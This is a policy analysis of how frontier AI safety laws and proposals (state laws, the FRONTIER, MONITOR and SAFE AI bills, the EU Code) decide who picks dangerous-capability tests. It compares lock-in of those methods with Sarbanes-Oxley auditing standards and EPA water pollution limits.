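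Even if a legislature extended such a defense to catastrophic risk, NIST's framework would not specify which test a developer should run. Under "measure," one of the framework's four functions, a company selects its own metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and documents any risks it will not or cannot measure. The version for generative AI lists help with chemical and biological weapons among its risks and suggests red-teaming, but it sets no pass mark. Two developers could both follow it carefully and still run completely different biological tests.

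A safe harbor of this kind is therefore likely to standardize paperwork. It would make a specific test unavoidable only if NIST added one to the framework. In Texas, that change could take effect without a legislative vote, because the law refers to the most recent version of the framework.

### Protection through private certification

A certificate could have more influence on which tests a developer runs. California's SB 813, which did not pass in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but an early version of the bill gave developers of certified models a defense against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

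The certifiers would have written the criteria. An organization applying for designation would have had to submit a plan explaining how it would measure risk and what it would require of developers, and the attorney general would have had to decide whether the plan was good enough. The legislature would not have named a method, but a developer that wanted the defense would have had to satisfy a certifier's requirements.

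The defense could have been worth a lot of money. In a made-up example, a developer faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $10 billion judgment. Complete protection is then worth about $10 million a year to the developer, which would run many tests it considered useless to get it. This is why protection from liability can influence testing far more than a $1 million fine.

Several certifiers with different methods would leave developers some choice, but developers might all go to the least demanding one, or to the one whose certificates had already held up in court. To keep them from all choosing the least demanding certifier, the attorney general would have to judge whether its tests were adequate, which again requires an official view about methods.

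Others think developers should not get a safe harbor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a set of comments on a proposed governance blueprint, treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, as the part of the blueprint that would give its other duties consequences. It criticizes the blueprint for stating this as a single principle and leaving open how to make it a workable standard. Without a safe harbor, developers have one less reason to use a named method, but they have to guess what a court will accept.

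### What an auditor would check

Auditors may influence American developers before any court does. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. These auditors will need criteria, which no federal statute supplies.

Some audits need no standard beyond the developer's own framework. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, would require a yearly audit of whether a large developer had substantially complied with its framework. The auditor would report significant deviations, assess the company's internal controls and describe the audit's methodology. An auditor could do all of this without judging which virology test is best.

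The bill also requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted" auditing approaches. That phrase has a settled meaning in finance, where auditors had shared standards for decades before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 expanded their work. Frontier AI auditors have only begun to write shared standards of their own. AEF-1, the standard that SecureBio built on, covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels," ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that could detect deception by the company.

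These criteria specify how closely an auditor should look and under what conditions. A developer aiming for a higher level would have to give the auditor more access and information, but it could still choose its own biological evaluations. A court or agency that adopted the levels would therefore require a process.

This could change when auditors have to judge whether a framework is adequate, because their safest course would be to approve tests that other auditors have already accepted.

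### Who would specify the tests under the federal bills

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer could face both California's rules and federal ones. The proposals differ most in who would do the testing.

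The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private bodies called independent verification organizations. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July. Trahan outlined a revised version on November 19, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three proposals and say it sets no binding federal safety standards. The details below come from the July text, and the revised bill may change some of them.

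Under the July text, a very large developer must hire a verifier to judge whether it has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This criterion for the outcome duty is hard to apply, because two verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the benefits of faster drug discovery outweigh a small chance of a pandemic.

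To get a license, a verifier proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and explains how it will keep them up to date. An Under Secretary of Commerce must find every element of the plan adequate. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if new technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete, or if models it has verified fail to reach the acceptable level, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

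Supporters see this as a way to avoid fixed methods. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, praises the bill because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute" and lets competing verifiers improve their methods. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, stresses in endorsements collected by Capitol Releases that verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes.

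That accountability is weaker than it sounds because catastrophes are rare. If a careless verifier approved ten models, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, an accident would have about a 10 percent chance of exposing the verifier each year. The Under Secretary could act earlier by finding that a model's safeguards were inadequate, but would need some way to measure their adequacy. The July text allows the Under Secretary to order new assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which is easier if verifiers use fixed procedures.

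Other parts of the July text could also narrow the choice of methods:

- The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and for verifiers' assessments.
- Verifiers are immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. The exception is willful misconduct, and a verifier that met its obligations and followed the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations cannot be guilty of it.
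- Before making the formal finding needed for a final order to suspend a model, the Secretary of Commerce must apply any relevant methods that the Secretary has published. A provisional order, which expires after 45 days, needs only a preliminary determination.

The immunity for verifiers is a safe harbor based on guidance, but it may have little effect on their methods, because they would have little to fear from lawsuits anyway. The rule about published methods could matter more. If the Secretary published a biological evaluation, every developer would know that its model might be tested with it in an emergency, and would want to see the result first, even though the bill would not require developers to run it.

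Much would depend on the staff who approve the plans. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critique on LessWrong, focuses on the weakness of their office. A small office could save time by approving new plans that resembled the first one it accepted. Verifiers would soon notice and might then compete mostly on price.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Judging by Parrillo's interviews, advance approval probably creates more pressure to use familiar methods than any other feature of the three proposals. A developer waiting to release a model loses money every day, so it would have little reason to submit an unusual evaluation if a familiar one had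 been approved in a month.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would give the choice to the government. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet official safety standards. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

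If the officials specified a test in those standards, they would be openly requiring a method, and nobody would need to infer it from auditors' habits. If they set only a required result, their own evaluators would still have to check it somehow, and developers would try to learn how. The embedded evaluators might vary their tests from company to company, which would make the tests harder to copy but the results harder to compare.

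Government testing would also need a lot of capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those by a new private industry. But it warns that requiring assessment before release would be effective only if CAISI can keep pace with every frontier model. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, which would give the agency time to hire but let auditors and verifiers develop their own practices first.

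| Law or proposal | Duty | Who names the method | Legal effect of following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Courts, drawing on rivals' practice and official guidance | Evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive |
| SB 53 (in force) | Publish and follow a safety framework | The developer | Avoids fines of up to $1 million per violation |
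| RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Publish and follow a safety framework | The developer, subject to any state rules | Avoids fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| Texas AI law (in force) | Avoid certain intentional harms | NIST or another recognized framework | Supports a defense if the company's own review finds the violation |
| Colorado AI Act (as enacted in 2024) | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | NIST, ISO or an equivalent framework | Supports a defense if the company finds and corrects the violation |
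| SB 813 (2025 proposal) | None, since certification is voluntary | A private certifier, with the attorney general's approval | A defense against some injury and damage claims |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text, since revised) | Hire a verifier to judge whether risk mitigation is acceptable | The verifier, with the Under Secretary's approval | A license and near-immunity for the verifier; no immunity for the developer |
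| MONITOR Act (bill) | Obtain approval before release | The regulator and independent verifiers | Helps the developer obtain approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Meet government safety standards | The government | Helps avoid a block on release; developers are liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |

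## Whether informally set methods become hard to change

A required method does little lasting harm if it is easy to replace when a better one comes along. One reason to keep methods out of statutes is to avoid lock-in, in which companies keep using a method because switching is costly. But if auditors, certifiers and officials informally settle on a method, developers could find it just as hard to switch, with nobody responsible for changing the method.

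### Statutes, standards and expectations

Regulations and official standards lie between a statute and an unwritten expectation. An agency or board can usually rewrite them without the legislature.

| | Method fixed in a statute | Method fixed in a regulation or official standard | Method fixed by expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can revise it | The legislature | An agency or standards board | Nobody in particular, though a regulator or a large audit firm can influence it |
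| How fast | Usually years | Months to decades | Overnight, or never |
| How visible it is | Anyone can read it | Anyone can read it, often with the reasons for it | Sometimes only insiders know it |
| Who can challenge it | Anyone can lobby, but courts rarely overturn it | Anyone can comment, and affected parties can often sue | A company can ignore it and take the risk |

Companies and auditors choose a method partly because others use it. This can make an informal expectation hard to change, even though in principle it can change faster than any law because nobody has to vote. Suppose five developers all run an old biological test, and a new test would give each of them better information worth €1 million a year. A developer that switches alone has to spend €3 million persuading its auditor that the new test is adequate. It would need three years to recover that money, and by then the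 new test might be out of date too. If all five switch together, the auditors accept the new test without anyone having to pay. So each developer waits for the others, although all five would gain from switching together. An official standard can solve this by setting a date on which everyone switches.

Unwritten expectations are also harder to challenge. Companies could challenge the guidance in *Appalachian Power* in court because the agency had put it in writing. An official's remark in one of the AI Office's private dialogues leaves no document to challenge, and outside scientists who would disagree with it may never hear about it.

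Frontier AI rules are too new to show how long an informal method lasts. Two American regimes have longer records, but both involve written texts, which makes them easier cases than an unwritten expectation.

### An auditing standard that lasted three years

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404 requires managers to assess whether their company's internal controls work. These are the checks that keep its accounts accurate, such as having one employee approve payments and another record them. At larger companies, an independent auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. Section 404 doesn't specify how to test a control.

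The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes standards for auditors, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2004 the board's Auditing Standard No. 2 turned the broad duty into detailed checks. The standard bound only auditors, but companies needed their auditors' opinions. The SEC had not yet given managers detailed guidance, so many managers organized their assessments around what the auditor would look for. Treasury & Risk's *SEC Approves PCAOB Auditing Standard 5* (2007) describes the act's first five years as a "documentation free-for-all."

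In May 2005 the PCAOB advised auditors to start with the greatest risks and work down. Nineteen months later it proposed replacing Standard No. 2, which suggests that the advice had not been enough. The PCAOB says it re-evaluated every significant aspect of the standard.

PCAOB received 175 comment letters on its draft of December 19, 2006, including one from the SBA Office of Advocacy (2007), a US government office that represents small businesses. The letters often contradicted each other. For example, according to PCAOB's *Statement on Adoption of Auditing Standard No. 5 and Related Proposals*, some people thought the draft gave auditors too much flexibility and others thought it gave them too little. Even so, the final version, *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), applied to fiscal years ending on or after November 15, 2007, less than eleven months after the draft appeared.

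The new standard cut several kinds of work, according to the SEC's notice in the Federal Register (2007). Auditors no longer had to evaluate the process managers had used for their own assessment. They could draw on what they had learned in earlier audits and rely more on other people's work. At a company with many sites, they could choose where to test based on risk rather than trying to cover a large share of the business. The SEC also said the new text had less "detail and specificity", so officials had deliberately reversed some of the drift.

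Accounting Today's *PCAOB Approves New Audit Standard No. 5* reports that the board also planned to adjust its inspections. Without that adjustment, the new standard might have changed little, because auditors who expect inspectors to look for the old paperwork have good reason to keep producing it.

Economists at the SEC (2009) surveyed finance executives about their costs before and after the 2007 reforms, which included new guidance for managers as well as Standard No. 5. These are the results for companies that also needed an auditor's opinion on their controls:

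| Cost of section 404 per company | Year before the reforms | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total | $2.87 million | $2.33 million | −19% |
| Median total | $1.19 million | $1.04 million | −13% |
| Mean audit fees for internal controls | $821,000 | $652,000 | −21% |
| Mean fees to outside vendors | $438,000 | $311,000 | −29% |

The reforms may not account for the whole fall in costs, because costs also fall as companies gain experience. Comparing companies at the same stage helps to separate the two effects. Companies in their second year of these audits paid significantly less after the reforms than second-year companies had paid before. For companies going through their first audit, the results were mixed, and the fall in mean cost was not statistically significant.

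About four-fifths of the average cost remained because companies still had to assess their controls and pay auditors to check them. In the same survey, 73 percent of executives said compliance had improved their internal controls, but most of those who compared the benefits with the costs thought the costs were greater. Insurance Journal's *SEC* (2011) reports that SEC staff later confirmed the decline in costs and defended the audit requirement as useful to investors.

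### Water limits from the 1970s

Under the US Clean Water Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studies an industry, identifies the best treatment technology that the industry can afford, and sets numeric limits on pollution based on how well that technology performs. EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines* explains that plants must meet the limits but need not install the technology.

Paper mills provide unusually good evidence of what plants install. EPA set limits for them in 1998 based on a bleaching process that replaces chlorine with chlorine dioxide. In *Ex ante and ex post cost estimates of the Cluster Rule*, EPA economists Morgan, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2014) tracked the mills that had to meet these limits. In 1997, 28 percent of those in operation had switched completely to chlorine dioxide. The share reached 90 percent by 2002 and 95 percent by 2005. Only one mill chose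 to bleach without any chlorine compound.

The model technology had become nearly universal, but the limits were probably only part of the reason. About half of the industry's switch came before 1998. Some mills may have switched early because EPA had proposed the rule in 1993, and others because of public pressure over pollution.

Mills also seem to have avoided equipment they didn't expect to need. The 1993 proposal would have required many of them to remove more lignin, the material that makes pulp brown, before bleaching it. Over half of the mills that ever installed oxygen systems for this purpose had done so by 1995, but only four more did between then and 1997. One observer at the time thought companies expected to meet the limits with chlorine dioxide alone. EPA dropped the lignin requirement from the final rule.

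When EPA gave the same industry an easy way to use different methods, many mills took it. A 2001 rule on air pollution let a mill set its own limit for each existing source in one part of the plant, provided the total stayed low enough. EPA had expected 48 furnaces to need new or upgraded dust filters, but only 13 got them. Morgan and colleagues put the yearly cost of compliance at $24.2 million, while EPA had predicted $80.6 million. Officials could judge these alternatives by adding up emissions, which is much easier than comparing two biological evaluations.

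For water pollution, departing from the model technology is harder. *Trouble Implementing TMDLs* (2001), an article by two economists in the magazine *Regulation*, says a plant that saves money by using a different technology may have to spend those savings on engineers and lawyers to get it approved. The plant also faces legal uncertainty if the technology misses the limit. Permits often specify how to operate installed equipment, so modifying it can require a costly permit change. The economists favor tradable pollution rights, which gives them a reason to stress the existing system's rigidity, but their explanation fits what the paper mills did.

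The limits themselves have lasted a long time. EPA's *Industrial Effluent Guidelines* lists the year of the last substantive revision for 59 industries. The limits for 22 of them were last revised in the 1970s, and a total of 42 were last revised in 1996 or earlier. The limits for cement, dairy products and rubber all date from 1974. Some old limits, such as those for processing photographic film, probably matter little because few businesses still do that work, but others cover large industries.

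EPA last revised the limits for organic chemicals and plastics in 1993, for example. The Environmental Integrity Project (2024), a campaign group, examined 31 petrochemical and plastics plants. At least 21 reported nitrogen above 8 milligrams per liter, a concentration that EPA had already said modern treatment could achieve. Four plants had less than 2 milligrams per liter, but only because they diluted their wastewater.

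The law requires EPA to review its limits every year and revise them where appropriate. *Water Pollution* (2012), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined how EPA did this from 2003 to 2010. EPA regularly screened 58 regulated industries and some unregulated ones, looked closely at 12, and chose three for new or updated limits. When screening, it ranked industries mainly by how toxic their wastewater was, and for most of them it did not check whether better treatment had become available. EPA officials told GAO that the agency had cut the program's staff by about 40 percent.

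Outsiders can push for revisions, but revisions take time. Two environmental groups petitioned EPA about paper mill pollution in October 1984. EPA refused, the groups sued, and in 1988 EPA agreed to act. It issued the final limits in 1998, and most took effect in 2001. Grist's *Green groups sue EPA over decades old water pollution rules* reports that EPA said in a 2023 review that it was "not prioritizing" updates for several industries. Environmental groups challenged that decision in a federal appeals court in April 2023, according to The Texas Tribune's *Environmental groups sue EPA over water pollution standards* (2023).

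Plants could not choose how to measure their pollution. EPA can enforce a numeric limit only if an approved test procedure exists for it. In 2001, GAO's *Environmental Protection* found that plants could not use newer monitoring technology to show compliance because EPA had not approved it, even though it detected smaller amounts of pollution, cost less and gave more reliable results. This is a warning for AI, where most of the dispute is about how to measure risk.

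### Why the auditing standard was easier to revise

Neither a duty to review the rules nor public participation explains the difference. EPA had such a duty, but most of its limits still went unrevised for decades, and both regimes allowed public participation.

A better explanation is who wanted the change. Companies paid for the detailed audits every year and could show officials the bills, and the revision lowered their costs. Revising a water limit usually makes it stricter, so the companies that understand the technology best have little reason to ask for a revision. Stephenson and Shabman, the economists who wrote the *Regulation* article, add that when a plant does much better than its limit, officials learn that a stricter one is possible. The people who would benefit from a stricter limit live downstream, and to get one they have to organize, find experts and sometimes go to court.

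The PCAOB also had less work to do. It had to replace one standard, while EPA has to study each industry's processes, costs and treatment options separately.

If AI follows this pattern, developers will strongly oppose being expected to run an uplift study that costs $20 million and delays releases. They will have much less reason to object to a cheap quiz that no longer provides any information. Safety researchers would then have to raise the objections, as the environmental groups did, and could do so only if they knew which tests officials were relying on.

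A purely informal expectation would probably be harder to revise than either of these rules, because no agency would be responsible for it and nobody could submit comments on it. But the handful of frontier developers can agree on a change more easily than thousands of public companies can.

### What could hold an AI test in place

Officials will want to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, and the easiest way to find out is to run the same tests on both. The Code's exemption for models similar to a reference model already depends on such a comparison. A developer that switches to a new benchmark has to run it on the old model too, or lose the comparison.

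This is a small problem for an automated question set, since the developer can usually rerun an old model within days. It is a much bigger problem for a study like Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, because repeating it with last year's models would take another eight weeks and another group of novices. Studies that need more time and people may therefore be harder to change, even though companies have more reason to complain about them.

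Reporting templates make methods somewhat harder to change. The STREAM standard, for example, covers chemical and biological benchmarks, so a developer with a new kind of laboratory study would need another format. If an official form had space only for benchmark scores, the developer would have to attach the study and persuade officials to read it.

Evaluators' credentials could also make methods harder to change. If officials credit people for publishing a respected evaluation method, as the Code does, they will usually get evaluators who are good but have professional reasons to defend established methods.

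Software already built for a test also gives a developer a reason to keep using it. Suppose a developer can run its existing test for €50,000 per model, while a new one would cost €2 million to build and €50,000 per model to run. Keeping the old test saves the developer €2 million, even though it can't recover what it already spent on that test. If it has also trained its models on cases resembling the old test, it knows roughly what score to expect, whereas the new test might produce an embarrassing result.

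### Tests that wear out

The Code's requirement that evaluations be "at least state-of-the-art" makes informally set methods less likely to become fixed, because a developer can't defend an outdated test by pointing out that everyone uses it. American water law has a similar phrase, "best available technology," but its limits still became outdated because EPA turned the phrase into numbers that stayed the same until the agency changed them. Under the Code, developers have to meet the standard directly as it changes. If the AI Office published a list of adequate tests, companies would follow it, and the Office would have to keep it current.

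AI tests also stop being useful sooner than water limits do. FrontierMath is a very hard mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. When its Tier 4 problems came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate good models from better ones.

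That took 14 months. If a regulator had started drafting a rule that named Tier 4 when the problems became known, and had worked as fast as the PCAOB did on Standard No. 5, the rule would have been useful for about three months.

Saturation should make a bad test hard to keep when a high score signals danger, but less so when it signals safety. Once every new model gets nearly everything right on a test of dangerous knowledge, a developer can't use the test to argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, so it has a reason to look for other evidence. But if every model refuses 99 percent of the dangerous requests in a safeguards benchmark, developers can advertise the result and officials can report progress. Hardly anyone involved would be in a hurry to replace the benchmark, even if attackers have moved on to requests it doesn't contain.

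A saturated test of dangerous knowledge could even help a developer claim the Code's exemption. If the reference model scores 97 percent, a far more capable successor can beat it by at most 3 points, which the developer might call a negligible margin. This argument should fail, because the exemption allows only state-of-the-art benchmarks and has other conditions. But an official would have to decide when the test had stopped being state of the art, and until then the developer would have a reason to keep using the test.

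The AI Act sets no fixed timetable for revising the Code. Under Article 56, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate the Code's review and adaptation "as appropriate," particularly as new standards emerge. Developers, by contrast, must reassess their own safety frameworks at least once a year. New guidance from the AI Office would probably be quicker than another round of drafting, since the first round took about nine months.

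### New tests from an old family

Developers could replace individual tests often and still gradually become locked into one type of test. When a biological question set becomes too easy, the simplest replacement is a harder one, because the developer can keep its software, scoring rules, staff and report headings. Developers would still be relying on written questions, and harder questions don't reveal much more about whether a novice could do the laboratory work. An outsider who saw new tests every year might not notice this lock-in.

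The older regimes both show this pattern. American producers made about 0.5 million tonnes of pulp with chlorine dioxide and no elemental chlorine in 1990, and 25.9 million in 2001. Over the same period, production without any chlorine compound never exceeded 0.3 million tonnes. Morgan and colleagues cite a case study which found that companies preferred such incremental changes to more radical ones, such as bleaching with ozone. The companies may have been right, since chlorine dioxide could meet strict limits on dioxins, but their new process still relied on chlorine chemistry. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a new standard replaced the old one within about three years, but the audit of internal controls remained, as did most of its cost.

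A stable family of methods lets evaluators improve with practice and lets researchers follow a trend over several generations of models. It does harm mainly when it takes the place of more informative work.

New kinds of methods can still appear. Two leading developers agreed to embedded evaluation in 2026, and OpenAI's researchers have begun to forecast misbehavior by replaying real conversations. So far, these methods have supplemented the older tests rather than replaced them.

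Adding a method is easier to defend than dropping one. Nobody will accuse a developer of hiding anything if it adds an uplift study and keeps its quiz, but if it drops the quiz because its scientists think it is worthless, an auditor may ask what the score would have been. Over several years, the set of expected tests could grow until much of the testing served no purpose, as happened with the procedures that the PCAOB eventually removed from audits.

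Officials could counter this by giving each method they recommend an expiry date. After perhaps 18 months, the AI Office would stop treating a recommended test as good evidence unless it had checked that the test was still informative. EPA's annual reviews left old limits in force whenever the agency did nothing, whereas a test would expire if the AI Office did nothing. Letting a water limit lapse could leave a plant free to pollute, but an AI developer would still have its broad duty to keep catastrophic risk acceptable after a test expired. The AI Office would first have to write its expectations down, and it would need enough staff to do the checking.
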